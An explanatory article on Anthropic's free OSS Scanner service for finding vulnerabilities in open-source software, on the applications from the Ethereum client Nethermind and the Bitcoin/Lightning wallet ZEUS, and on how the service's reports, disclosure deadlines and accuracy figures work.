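# Nethermind, ZEUS and Anthropic's OSS Scanner: crypto projects apply for AI security scans

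## The two projects and the service they applied to

OSS Scanner is a free service from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. It uses Anthropic's strongest models to search open-source software for security flaws and sends the findings to the software's maintainers without human review. Anthropic launched the service on 8 October 2026, and two cryptocurrency projects applied to join the next day: Nethermind, which makes software for running the Ethereum network, and ZEUS, which makes a Bitcoin wallet for phones. An application does not mean that Anthropic has accepted the project, scanned its code or found anything wrong with it.

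### Nethermind and Ethereum's clients

Ethereum is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, without a central operator. It records payments in ether, the network's currency, and the running of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. A computer takes part by running client software. Since September 2022, a full participant has needed two clients: a consensus client, which follows the voting on which block of transactions comes next, and an execution client, which processes the transactions in each block. The votes are cast by validators, who stake ether and can lose some of it if they break the rules.

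Nethermind is an execution client. For each transaction it checks that the sender's digital signature is valid, that the transaction is the next in that sender's sequence, and that the account can cover the amount and the fee. Then it executes the transaction, which may mean moving some ether or running a contract. The result is a new state, meaning the balance of every account plus the code and data of every contract. In outline:

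new state = F(old state, transactions in the block)

Ethereum's public specification defines the rule F. Each block includes a short fingerprint of the state it should produce, and a client rejects the block if its own result doesn't match. Clients can therefore differ in programming language, speed and use of disk space, but they must compute exactly the same result from F.

Ethereum has more than one client because independent clients make the network "more resilient to attacks and bugs", according to Ethereum documentation quoted by Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain computers for its customers. Separate teams seldom make the same mistake, so a flaw in one client should affect only the machines that run it. This protection weakens as any one client becomes dominant. Chainstack lists five execution clients in regular use, with their shares: Geth (36%), Nethermind (23%), Reth (13.9%),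 Besu (11.9%) and Erigon (4.5%). The figures are undated and come from a site that counts computers, not staked ether, so they are only a rough guide to how much voting weight depends on each client. Still, Nethermind is in second place with about a fifth of the network, which makes it a significant piece of shared infrastructure.

Nethermind is the name of both a company and its Ethereum client. According to the company's *Introduction and overview*, it was founded in 2017 and received a grant in 2018 from the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development. Its developers built the client on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and it runs on Linux, Windows and macOS. Other programs can query the client for ledger data over a standard interface, so wallets and exchanges may depend on it without their customers knowing. The company's other work, according to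 QuickNode's *Nethermind by Demerzel Solutions*, includes tools for formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), AI auditing of smart contracts, and clients for Starknet, a separate network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The application of 9 October concerned the Ethereum client.

### ZEUS and a small payment

A Bitcoin wallet holds private keys, which are secret numbers used to produce signatures. The coins themselves are entries on Bitcoin's ledger, and nobody can spend them without those signatures.

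Suppose Mara wants to buy a coffee for 5,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). Her phone writes a transaction, signs it with her private key and broadcasts it. Anyone on the network can check the signature against the matching public key without learning the private key. The café then waits for a block to include the payment, and blocks arrive about every ten minutes. If a company held Mara's key, she would be asking the company to pay, and it could refuse or go bankrupt. In a self-custodial wallet she holds the key herself, so nobody can veto the payment, but she can't recover the money if she loses both the key and its backup.

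Ten minutes is a long time to wait for coffee, and the fee may be high relative to the price. Lightning, a payment network on top of Bitcoin, avoids both problems by using channels. Mara had earlier opened a channel with a Lightning node, a computer that relays payments. To open it, she locked 100,000 satoshis in a Bitcoin transaction that only she and the node together can spend. The café has a channel with the same node.

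1. The café picks a random secret and puts its hash in the invoice. A hash is a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the secret and practically impossible to reverse.
2. Mara's wallet offers the node 5,001 satoshis on condition that it produces the secret behind that hash.
3. The node offers the café 5,000 satoshis on the same condition and keeps one as its fee.
4. The café reveals the secret to collect its money, and the node uses the secret to collect from Mara.

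Mara's channel now holds 94,999 satoshis for her and 5,001 for the node. Both sides have signed a transaction that would pay out this split, but neither publishes it until one of them wants to close the channel. The blockchain records only the channel's opening and closing, not the coffee purchases in between. An old split might pay one side more than the current one, so each update lets either side take all the money in the channel if the other publishes an outdated split. Besides looking after a key, a Lightning wallet therefore has to keep an accurate, current record of its channels and come online often enough to notice if the other side cheats.

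ZEUS is an app for Android and iOS, described in its repository as both a self-custodial wallet for Bitcoin and Lightning and a remote manager for nodes elsewhere. As a wallet, it runs a complete Lightning node inside the app. ZEUS's documentation identifies this node as LND, a widely used open-source implementation that ZEUS did not write. As a remote manager, the app controls a node that the user keeps at home or on a rented server, and the keys stay on that node rather than on the phone. The app can also connect through LNDHub to accounts on somebody else's node. The node's operator then holds the money, so whether a ZEUS user has self-custody depends on the set-up.

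The embedded node does much of its work on the phone to protect the user's privacy. It downloads compact filters and checks them locally to find the blocks relevant to its user, which ZEUS says keeps the company from learning anything about the user's balance on the blockchain. The node also works out the route of each Lightning payment on the phone.

Receiving money is harder than sending it because a new user has no channel through which a payment can arrive. ZEUS therefore runs Olympus, a Lightning service provider, which is a well-connected node that opens channels for customers when they need them. A user can issue an invoice without a channel, and Olympus opens one and delivers the payment almost at once, without waiting for the blockchain to confirm the opening. ZEUS says Olympus also wraps the invoices so that payers do not see the public key of the recipient's node. The service is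 on by default in the app, and users can turn it off.

So the wallet relies on a company's server even though the company does not hold the keys. In Bitcoin Magazine's interview *Bitcoin Lightning Wallet ZEUS Isn’t Going Anywhere*, Evan Kaloudis of ZEUS said the project would not compromise on self-custody or the absence of identity checks, and he expected thousands of people to keep using the app even without Olympus. The software also keeps changing. ZEUS had announced version 13.0.0 by June 2026, and every release adds code that may contain new mistakes.

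### The vocabulary of a security report

Both projects are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code under its licence. ZEUS uses the AGPLv3, which requires people who distribute a modified version, or offer it to users over a network, to share their source code as well. Much commercial software depends on open-source code, and Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that unpaid workers often run the projects behind it.

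A project's maintainers have authority over its code. An outsider who wants to change something sends them a pull request, a public proposal that shows exactly which lines would change, and they merge it or turn it down. Projects also apply to OSS Scanner by pull request, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page. The pull request would add the project to the service, and anyone can read it before Anthropic decides on the application.

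A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to cause harm, such as crashing a machine, reading private data or taking control of the system, whereas most bugs are merely annoying. Severity ratings reflect how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. One common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated high and 9.0 and above rated critical. The rating depends on the setting, because the same error matters more in code that handles data from strangers on the internet than in a tool that only the developers run.

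A flaw that a model reports is a candidate vulnerability until a person confirms it. If the flaw doesn't exist, or no attacker could reach it, the report is a false positive. Ruling out each false positive takes time because someone has to read the code closely, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that has tried one of Anthropic's models on this work, warns that the effort compounds over thousands of findings. Triage is the work of checking reports, removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. A proof of concept, which is a small program or input that triggers the flaw, makes triage much quicker because the maintainer can run it and see what happens. It is also a step towards a working attack, which is one reason to keep it private until a fix is out.

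In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. Anthropic already had such a process before OSS Scanner. Outside security firms check what the models find, and the maintainers hear about the flaws the firms confirm. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects this way by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

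### Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and the Cyber Mission

The models behind the scanner include Claude Mythos, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes as Anthropic's most cyber-capable family. Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws because it is good at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a program that a great deal of other software uses to process video. Automated tests had run the vulnerable line of code five million times without catching the problem.

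A model that can find such flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. To address this, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the model before others had anything similar, so that they could repair important software first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. About 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a post from June, announced the addition of about 150 more. The partners went on to find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) records that a successor, Claude Mythos 5, had joined the Preview model by August. On 6 October, two days before the scanner's launch, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme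 through which vetted security teams can apply to use its models directly.

Anthropic (2026) announced OSS Scanner on 8 October as one of two parts of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which it presented as a long-term commitment to the people who defend widely used systems. The other part is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, for the industrial equipment behind power grids, water systems and transport. Its eleven founding partners, among them the security company CrowdStrike and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, get Claude models, threat research and help from Anthropic engineers. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that operators often cannot take a plant offline to patch it, so known flaws may stay open for years. Open-source projects pay nothing for their scans, but *Anthropic's plan to protect critical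 infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not specified whether the infrastructure partners would get the models free.

The two halves respond to the same problem. Anthropic concluded from Glasswing that finding flaws had become easy but checking and repairing them had not, and its own open-source work had run into the same trouble. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The rest were awaiting review, and some were presumably real. According to Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026), some open-source organisations then asked Anthropic for everything the model had found in their code, including unreviewed findings. OSS Scanner makes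 this a standing offer to projects that enrol, and those that do not still get the slower, reviewed reports.

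## What Nethermind and ZEUS asked for, and how Anthropic chooses projects

Nethermind asked Anthropic to scan its entire code repository, and ZEUS asked for a scan of its mobile app. Both projects applied on 9 October 2026. Their applications were pending that day, and no later decision is known.

### The two requests

Nethermind asked for a scan of the client that operators run in production and the plug-ins and tools in the same repository. The team wrote in its application that a vulnerability could affect the operation of Ethereum nodes, the correct execution of transactions and the security of infrastructure.

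Leaving out the plug-ins would have excluded important code, because Nethermind's developers built some core functions as plug-ins. One of them takes instructions from the consensus client, and the software can't follow the network without it. The tools, which include programs for measuring performance and generating documentation, matter less because developers run them on their own machines. Including them probably means more minor reports for Nethermind to sort through.

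ZEUS asked for a scan of its app, mainly of how it handles payments, private keys and Lightning connections. Much of that work happens in code that ZEUS did not write. When the app acts as a wallet, the embedded LND node manages the channels and signs the transactions, and LND has its own repository and maintainers. A scan of the app could examine how ZEUS stores secrets and passes instructions to LND, but LND's maintainers would normally have to fix a flaw in LND itself. It is unclear whether Anthropic would scan LND's code as well. Olympus, the server that opens channels for ZEUS users, appears to fall outside the request, which is for the mobile app.

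Other applicants have also been unsure what to count as a project. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, one question was whether the developer of a single Linux driver should enrol the driver or the whole kernel, the core of the operating system. A driver's maintainer has no authority over the rest of the kernel, but the driver is hard to test without it.

### How a project enrols

A core maintainer applies by opening a pull request in OSS Scanner's public repository on GitHub, a website that hosts code. The restriction to core maintainers matters because the reports may describe unfixed flaws. If a stranger could enrol Nethermind, Anthropic might send them a list of ways to attack it. Anthropic therefore has to check that the applicant has authority over the project.

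But an applicant with authority over a project can still have bad intentions. An attacker spent about two years earning a maintainer's position at XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, and then planted a backdoor, which other developers discovered in 2024. Engadget notes that the backdoor could have given hackers administrative control over millions of systems. Checking the applicant's authority would not have stopped the attacker from enrolling the project.

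The application includes a configuration file that describes the project, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Maintainers can also specify which parts of the code to examine, which data might come from an attacker, how serious they consider each kind of flaw and what sort of patch would help them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) lists these options and reports Anthropic's warning that the scanner can get a project's security assumptions wrong.

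Those assumptions are not always obvious from the code. An Ethereum client can't trust any block or message from another computer, but it can usually trust the settings its operator chose. For ZEUS, the assumptions depend on how the customer uses it. Someone who manages a node at home trusts that node completely, while someone with an LNDHub account trusts the node's operator with the money but probably doesn't want the operator to be able to take over the phone. Without guidance, a model might report intended behaviour as a flaw or overlook a real one.

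The maintainer also has to supply an isolated test environment without internet access, where the model can build and run the software to test suspected flaws instead of only reading the code. The isolation should keep these tests from touching live systems or spending real money.

Cutting off the internet is awkward for software whose purpose is to talk to other computers, but both projects have ways around it:

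- **Nethermind** can use Ethereum's public test suites. A typical test supplies a starting state, some transactions and the state that should result, so the client doesn't need a live network to show whether it has computed the right answer.
- **ZEUS** can use Bitcoin's regression test mode, which creates a private blockchain on one machine. The developer produces blocks on demand, without the ten-minute wait, and can open and close Lightning channels with worthless coins.

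The scanner may also be unable to run ZEUS's iPhone app. Apple's tools for building iPhone apps run only on Apple computers, so the scanner could run only the Android app if it requires a Linux environment. The two apps share much of their code, so a scan of the Android app would still cover much of the iPhone app.

Anthropic then decides on each application individually. Outsiders should be able to see if Nethermind or ZEUS is accepted, because merging the pull request adds the project's files to the public repository. The scan reports go to the maintainers by email, so the findings may not become public.

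Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, according to Constantin. That is very little for a project whose users may keep their savings in its software, so maintainers have a strong reason to check every finding and proposed patch themselves.

### The other applicants

Nethermind and ZEUS were among many applicants. Maintainers had submitted 116 applications by the time of the announcement, according to Infobae, which took the figure from The Hacker News, a security news site. Root.cz later put the number at about 240. Its article is undated, but it refers to the launch day as "Thursday", which suggests that it appeared within about a week of 8 October.

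Root.cz describes the 240 projects as signed up. Projects sign up by opening a pull request, so the figure probably counts applications rather than projects Anthropic has accepted. Most of what is known about the applicants comes from coverage of the crypto projects, which also included VirtEngine, but the service is open to all kinds of software.

### Criteria borrowed from OSS-Fuzz

Anthropic modelled the service on OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service that Google launched in December 2016. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes and other errors. OSS-Fuzz does this continuously on Google's computers. In its first five months it found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Google found over 1,000 bugs in 47 open source projects* (2017). It often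 found new bugs within hours of developers introducing them.

Joining OSS-Fuzz took a lot of work. Developers had to write fuzz targets, small programs that pass the generated inputs to the code under test, and then fix whatever turned up. Many did this in their spare time, so Google offered up to $20,000 to projects that integrated well. To qualify, a project needed a large user base or a critical role in global IT infrastructure. OSS Scanner requires a configuration file and a test environment. Preparing these may be less work than writing good fuzz targets, which may partly explain why so many projects applied so quickly.

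Anthropic applies a similar test. Infobae reports that a project must have a critical impact on infrastructure and user security, and Help Net Security adds that the service focuses on established projects. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to accept a new or little-used project, even if its code is good.

The word "and" in Anthropic's rule can be read two ways, and the difference matters more to ZEUS than to Nethermind. Under Google's 2017 rule, a popular app could qualify even if no other software relied on it, and so could an obscure library that thousands of programs used. Anthropic's rule is stricter if a project must be important to both infrastructure and users, but much the same if either is enough.

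A project's age, licence and number of users are fairly easy to establish. Importance is harder to measure. One attempt is the criticality score developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that also supports OSS-Fuzz. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines public signals such as a project's age, its number of contributors, how often they change the code and how many other projects appear to depend on it:

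score = Σ wᵢ × [log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))] ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the value of a signal, wᵢ is its weight, and Tᵢ is a threshold above which a higher value does not raise the score. The logarithms keep very large projects from dominating the scale. For example, with a threshold of 5,000 contributors, a project with 100 contributors gets 0.54 for that signal and one with 1,000 gets 0.81.

Such a score works better for libraries than for Nethermind or ZEUS. It does not count Nethermind's share of the Ethereum network or the money in ZEUS wallets. ZEUS would also get a low score for dependent projects, because people use it directly and few developers build on it. Deciding case by case lets Anthropic consider facts the formula misses.

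Anthropic's last requirement is that maintainers already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity and have time to investigate more. A team that is behind on confirmed flaws would gain little from unconfirmed ones, and might fix the serious problems more slowly. The requirement also makes the scanner a poor fit for some of the projects that most need help, such as a widely used library with one unpaid maintainer.

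### How the two projects measure up

Anthropic's view of the two applications is not public, so any assessment of their chances is inference.

Nethermind has a strong case that it is important because it is the second most widely used Ethereum execution client. It also looks established because the company dates from 2017 and the client is open source under the LGPL-3.0 licence. Other clients would keep running if Nethermind failed, which limits the damage, but a client that widely used is still important.

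ZEUS's case rests mainly on user security. The app can hold the keys to its users' money, and no company can reverse a theft. Its public licence and long series of releases also suggest an established project. Evan Kaloudis expected thousands of users to stay even without Olympus, which suggests a loyal following but not a very large one. ZEUS is also less important as infrastructure, since other Lightning wallets and nodes can operate without it. It would have a good chance if a serious risk to users is enough, and a weaker one if Anthropic also requires wide use or a critical role in infrastructure.

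Capacity is the hardest criterion to judge from outside. Nethermind sells smart contract audits, so it probably has people who can assess security reports, but its request for a scan of the whole repository could give them a lot to do. ZEUS has a smaller codebase, but its team must look after both the app and Olympus. Neither project can safely publish its unfixed vulnerabilities, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is keeping up with the serious reports it already receives.

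## What an accepted project receives

An accepted project gets a scan of its code, a bundle of unreviewed reports by email, and further scans later. Nethermind and ZEUS will receive these only if Anthropic accepts them.

### The scans

After the first scan, later scans look for vulnerabilities in new code and for older vulnerabilities that the scanner missed, according to Help Net Security. Rescanning the same code can be worthwhile because a language model may analyze a file differently each time, and because Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the code is safe.

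Anthropic decides how often to repeat the scans based on demand, how widely people use the project, and other factors. A flaw introduced after one scan could reach users before the next, so the scanner can't replace a project's own checks before a release.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how the scanner works inside, such as how it divides code among models or how much confidence it requires before reporting a flaw. The closest public account covers different scans, from Project Glasswing, in which the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, took part. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running with Glasswing's harness, the software that gives a model tasks and tools. OSS Scanner may work similarly, since Anthropic based it on its experience with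 Glasswing, but that is a guess.

Anthropic has announced one planned addition, a search for unnecessary attack surface. Attack surface is the code that an attacker can reach, whether or not it has a known flaw. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models can do in security, used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects and reported 493 issues, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). Of these, 162 were combinations of security settings that the software accepted without warning users or explaining the joint effect, and 94 of those combinations silently switched off a protection. In one server, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings removed the requirement that visitors present a certificate.

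The team turned its method into reusable instructions for Claude, and in October Anthropic was working to build them into OSS Scanner. They could be useful for software like Nethermind, whose operators choose their own settings. Maintainers would also receive a different kind of report. Some of the issues involved code that anyone could reach before logging in, but Anthropic said these were not immediately exploitable on their own, so a busy team might reasonably leave them until last.

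### What is in a report

A report can have four parts, which *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l’IA* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, lists. Each helps the maintainer check something different:

- An explanation of the flaw. The maintainer can compare it with the code and see whether the model has understood what the program does. A person who knows the design may spot a mistake here within minutes.
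- A self-contained way to reproduce the flaw. Running it shows whether the fault exists. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software is in use across the internet, told Anthropic that a working exploit is "basically job done" because an engineer can verify it at once.
- Information that helps to establish when the flaw entered the code. This tells the maintainer which releases need a fix and which users need a warning.
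- A proposed patch, when the scanner has one. The maintainer can apply it, repeat the reproduction to see whether the fault has gone, and run the project's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken.

If the report doesn't identify the exact change that introduced the flaw, the maintainer can also use the reproduction to find that change. They run the reproduction on a version halfway through the project's history, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Searching 1,000 changes this way takes about ten tests.

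A patch can pass every test and still be incomplete. In its study of attack surface, the Frontier Red Team found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, even if the administrator had excluded the feature the code belonged to. Anthropic supplied patches, and OpenSSH's maintainers released a version that checked for the exclusion earlier. Claude then found two gaps in the new check. Anthropic and the maintainers made further changes, and a default build of the next release had about a fifth less code that strangers could reach before logging in. OpenSSH got this help outside OSS Scanner, but its experience is a good reason to scan code again after a repair.

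### Telling the scanner what to trust

A report can include a working reproduction and still be wrong, because the reproduction shows that certain data causes a fault, but not that an attacker could supply that data. The scanner needs information about which inputs an attacker might control, and this is probably the most useful guidance maintainers can provide.

Guidance on severity is also useful. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that lets a stranger crash a machine over the internet, without exposing or altering any data, typically scores 7.5, which is high but not critical. An Ethereum client's maintainers might rate it higher, because one such flaw could take a large part of the network offline. A wallet crash is usually an annoyance, unless it keeps the app offline so long that the user misses an attempt to cheat in a Lightning channel. Teams might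 also differ on patches, with one wanting the smallest possible change and another wanting a new test with every fix.

This example shows what can go wrong without guidance. The wallet, Larch, and its flaw are both invented, and Larch does not represent ZEUS.

1. Larch stores its settings, including the address of the user's Lightning node, in a file in the app's private storage.
2. The model notices that Larch reads the address without checking that it is valid. It assumes that an attacker could write to the file.
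3. To test this, the model puts a nonsensical address in the file and starts the app. The app crashes.
4. The maintainers receive a report of a high-severity flaw that lets an attacker disable the wallet. The report includes a working reproduction and a patch.

The maintainers run the reproduction, and Larch crashes as the report describes. But only Larch writes to that file, and the phone's operating system keeps other apps out of it. Someone who could change the file would already control the app or the phone, and could do much worse than crash the wallet. Larch has a small bug that is worth fixing, but the model mistook it for a vulnerability because it was wrong about who controls the input.

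The maintainers could prevent a repeat by telling the scanner to trust the settings file and to treat invoices, links and messages from other nodes as hostile. That guidance would be correct only while the app stayed the same. If Larch later let users import their settings by scanning a QR code, a stranger could supply the address by persuading a user to scan one, and the missing check would become a real vulnerability. The scanner might not report it if it were still instructed to trust the settings.

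Many projects already write down such assumptions in a threat model, a document that describes who might attack the software and what it is supposed to withstand. According to *not a security issue* (2026), a blog post that draws on about 500 code repositories with threat models, the exclusion that projects copy most often comes from Google's Chrome browser. Under this exclusion, an attack on the browser doesn't count as a flaw if the attacker can already run programs as the user, because a browser can't defend itself against the operating system. A wallet project might not want to copy this exclusion unchanged. If the wallet's PIN is supposed to protect the user's money on a stolen phone, a way around the PIN is a flaw even though the thief has the phone.

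Some evidence suggests that this preparation helps. The Apache Software Foundation found that scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the AI models spent less effort rediscovering decisions the project had already documented. It also produced fewer findings outside the project's scope. Those scans were not part of OSS Scanner, and the saving would vary by project, but documenting these decisions should reduce repeated work here too.

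### When a flaw becomes public

Anthropic sets no mandatory deadline for disclosing findings that nobody has reviewed because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026), they may contain errors. If Anthropic later validates a finding through its coordinated disclosure programme, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers of the validation. Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software* therefore wrongly applies the 90-day period to potential vulnerabilities in general.

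If the scanner emails a report to a project on 1 November 2026, the email doesn't start a deadline. If Anthropic's reviewers confirm the flaw and Anthropic notifies the maintainers on 1 December, a 90-day period would run from that notice and end on 1 March 2027.

Anthropic announced on 16 November that it would shorten the 90-day period to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others. The change applies to vulnerabilities it reports to maintainers on or after 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the new policy does not cover findings without human review, such as those from OSS Scanner.

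That wording leaves some doubt about which deadline applies to findings that arrive unreviewed in 2026 and are validated in 2027. Suppose the flaw in the example above is high-severity and Anthropic sends the notice on 1 February 2027 instead. If the notice counts as the report, the 30 days end on 3 March. If the November email counts, the old period applies and ends on 2 May. The two deadlines are two months apart, so a maintainer in this position should ask Anthropic which date it will use.

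Maintainers have some room to negotiate the deadline for a validated finding. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a team that is making progress may get 14 more days. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' view of a flaw's severity, which can decide whether they have 30 days or 45. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose it after seven days, but may allow seven more if the maintainers are working on a fix and ask for time.

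After a patch comes out, Anthropic usually waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. It may shorten this wait if earlier publication would help defenders against attacks already under way, or extend it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

Anthropic has also said it will agree on a timetable with the maintainers if a fix requires changing a technical specification. This could matter to Nethermind, which can't change Ethereum's rules by itself.

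Maintainers have good reason to hurry even without a deadline. Anthropic shortened its periods partly because it expects that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The code is public, so an attacker with a capable model could secretly run a similar search.

### Pausing, credit and data

A project can pause the automated reports, for example when it has more than it can check, or opt out and go back to receiving only reports that people have reviewed. Under its policy for reviewed findings, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of them. That policy doesn't cover unreviewed scanner reports, so a project's first bundle may arrive without such an agreement.

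When a project publishes a security notice, it matters who gets credit for finding the flaw or writing the patch. For reviewed reports, Anthropic labels the flaws that AI discovered and states where each candidate patch came from. The origin of a patch matters to some maintainers because their projects restrict or refuse code written by AI. The FAQ on Anthropic's service page covers the scanner's rules on credit and data security.

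The source code is not secret, but the reports may include working ways to trigger unfixed flaws, and anyone who broke into a maintainer's mailbox could read them. A project like Nethermind or ZEUS would be wise to limit who receives the reports. According to Infobae, the technology news site SiliconANGLE noted at the launch that Anthropic had not specified what happens to the code it analyses.

Engadget quotes Anthropic's warning that reports may be "incorrect or invalid". They may also exaggerate a flaw's severity.

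### Who pays

The Defender Advantage Fund pays for the free scans, according to Infobae, although SiliconANGLE found that Anthropic had not otherwise specified who covers the computing costs. Anthropic created the fund in August with $35 million in Claude credits, which are prepaid use of its models. Its real cost is the computing behind the credits, which may be well below their list price. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much of the fund is for OSS Scanner or what happens when the credits run out.

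The fund's credits don't cover the maintainers' time. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, argues that Anthropic's efforts are shifting the burden of triage onto maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. OSS Scanner also leaves triage to maintainers, but it does so openly and only for projects that ask for a scan. That makes the arrangement fairer, but someone, often an unpaid volunteer, still has to do the work.

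### The paid alternative

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a scanner mainly for companies. Both Claude Security and OSS Scanner search code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches, and neither gives users direct access to Claude Mythos. They differ in who can use them and how much control the user has.

| | OSS Scanner | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Open-source projects that Anthropic accepts | Organisations with a Claude Enterprise plan |
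| Price | Free | A premium seat for each user, plus the cost of each scan |
| What it scans | The enrolled project | Any repositories the customer connects |
| Who sets the timing of scans | Anthropic | The customer, or the service according to the risk of each change |
| How findings arrive | By email | In a dashboard and in the team's other tools |

Anthropic charges for a scan by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model reads and writes, so a large repository will usually cost more to scan than a small one. It adds no platform fee.

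Claude Security does more to track findings. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) describes an update, in public testing since October, that marks a finding as fixed when a patch arrives and reopens it if the flaw returns. A maintainer who gets reports by email would probably have to track this by hand. The update also writes a threat model from the customer's code, which the customer can correct and later scans use to rate severity. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the software company Vanta, said the findings matched his team's priorities after it added its own risk policy. His comment is a customer's endorsement rather than a test, but it is consistent with Apache's experience.

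A Claude Security project can include several repositories, so the service can find flaws in how separate programs work together. This could suit a wallet like ZEUS, which divides its work between an app, an embedded node and a company server. An organisation could also use the paid service for private code, which OSS Scanner does not accept. For a volunteer project with no budget, the free scanner is the more realistic choice, provided somebody has time to read the reports.

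## How far the unreviewed reports can be trusted

Most of the severe flaws that OSS Scanner reports are probably real, judging by a small test of an early version. Its severity ratings are less reliable. Nobody has published evidence of how many flaws it misses, or of how well it works on blockchain code.

### Why Anthropic dropped human review

By the launch, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found. One Infobae article describes them as reviewed and confirmed, but another, *Anthropic ofrece informes sobre vulnerabilidades a los proyectos de código abierto* (2026), describes them only as reviewed and classified. The second description is probably right, because two days before the launch CNA reported 5,500 verified flaws from Anthropic's own open-source scanning.

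The backlog of unreviewed candidates has kept growing. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic had 23,019 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates, and the firms had reviewed 6,376. Between those dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else.

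To review a finding, a firm has to reproduce the flaw, judge whether it is a genuine bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by 2 November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports. Duplicates account for some of the gap, and Anthropic attributes much of the rest to a lack of capacity.

Some maintainers preferred not to wait for review. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unreviewed reports by late May, and nearly 5,000 by the scanner's launch in October, according to Infobae. Yet its count of such reports on 2 November was 3,225. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it withdrew. If the October and November figures count the same kind of report, Anthropic removed roughly a third of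 the total. Maintainers had already received those reports and may have spent time on them.

These 3,225 reports make up most of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic says it has disclosed, so that total is not a count of confirmed flaws.

### The test of 97 findings

The best evidence about the scanner itself comes from a test of an early version. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 findings from 48 projects. The scanner had rated all of them high or critical. Help Net Security gives the results that Anthropic reported:

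| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for coordinated disclosure | 85 | 87.6% |
| Genuine, but duplicated a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11.3% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1.0% |

Only one of the 97 findings was wrong, but a maintainer would have had nothing new to fix in 12 of them, about one in eight. Duplicates take less time to handle than false alarms, but someone still has to recognise them.

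A sample of 97 leaves some uncertainty. If the findings were a random sample of the scanner's severe findings, a 95% interval for the share that meets the criteria is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 85/97, n is 97 and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The formula gives a range of roughly 80% to 93%. For invalid findings it gives 0.2% to 5.6%, so the true share could be several times the 1% in the test. Both ranges are probably a little too narrow, because the sample averages two findings per project and a single misunderstanding of a project can cause errors in several reports.

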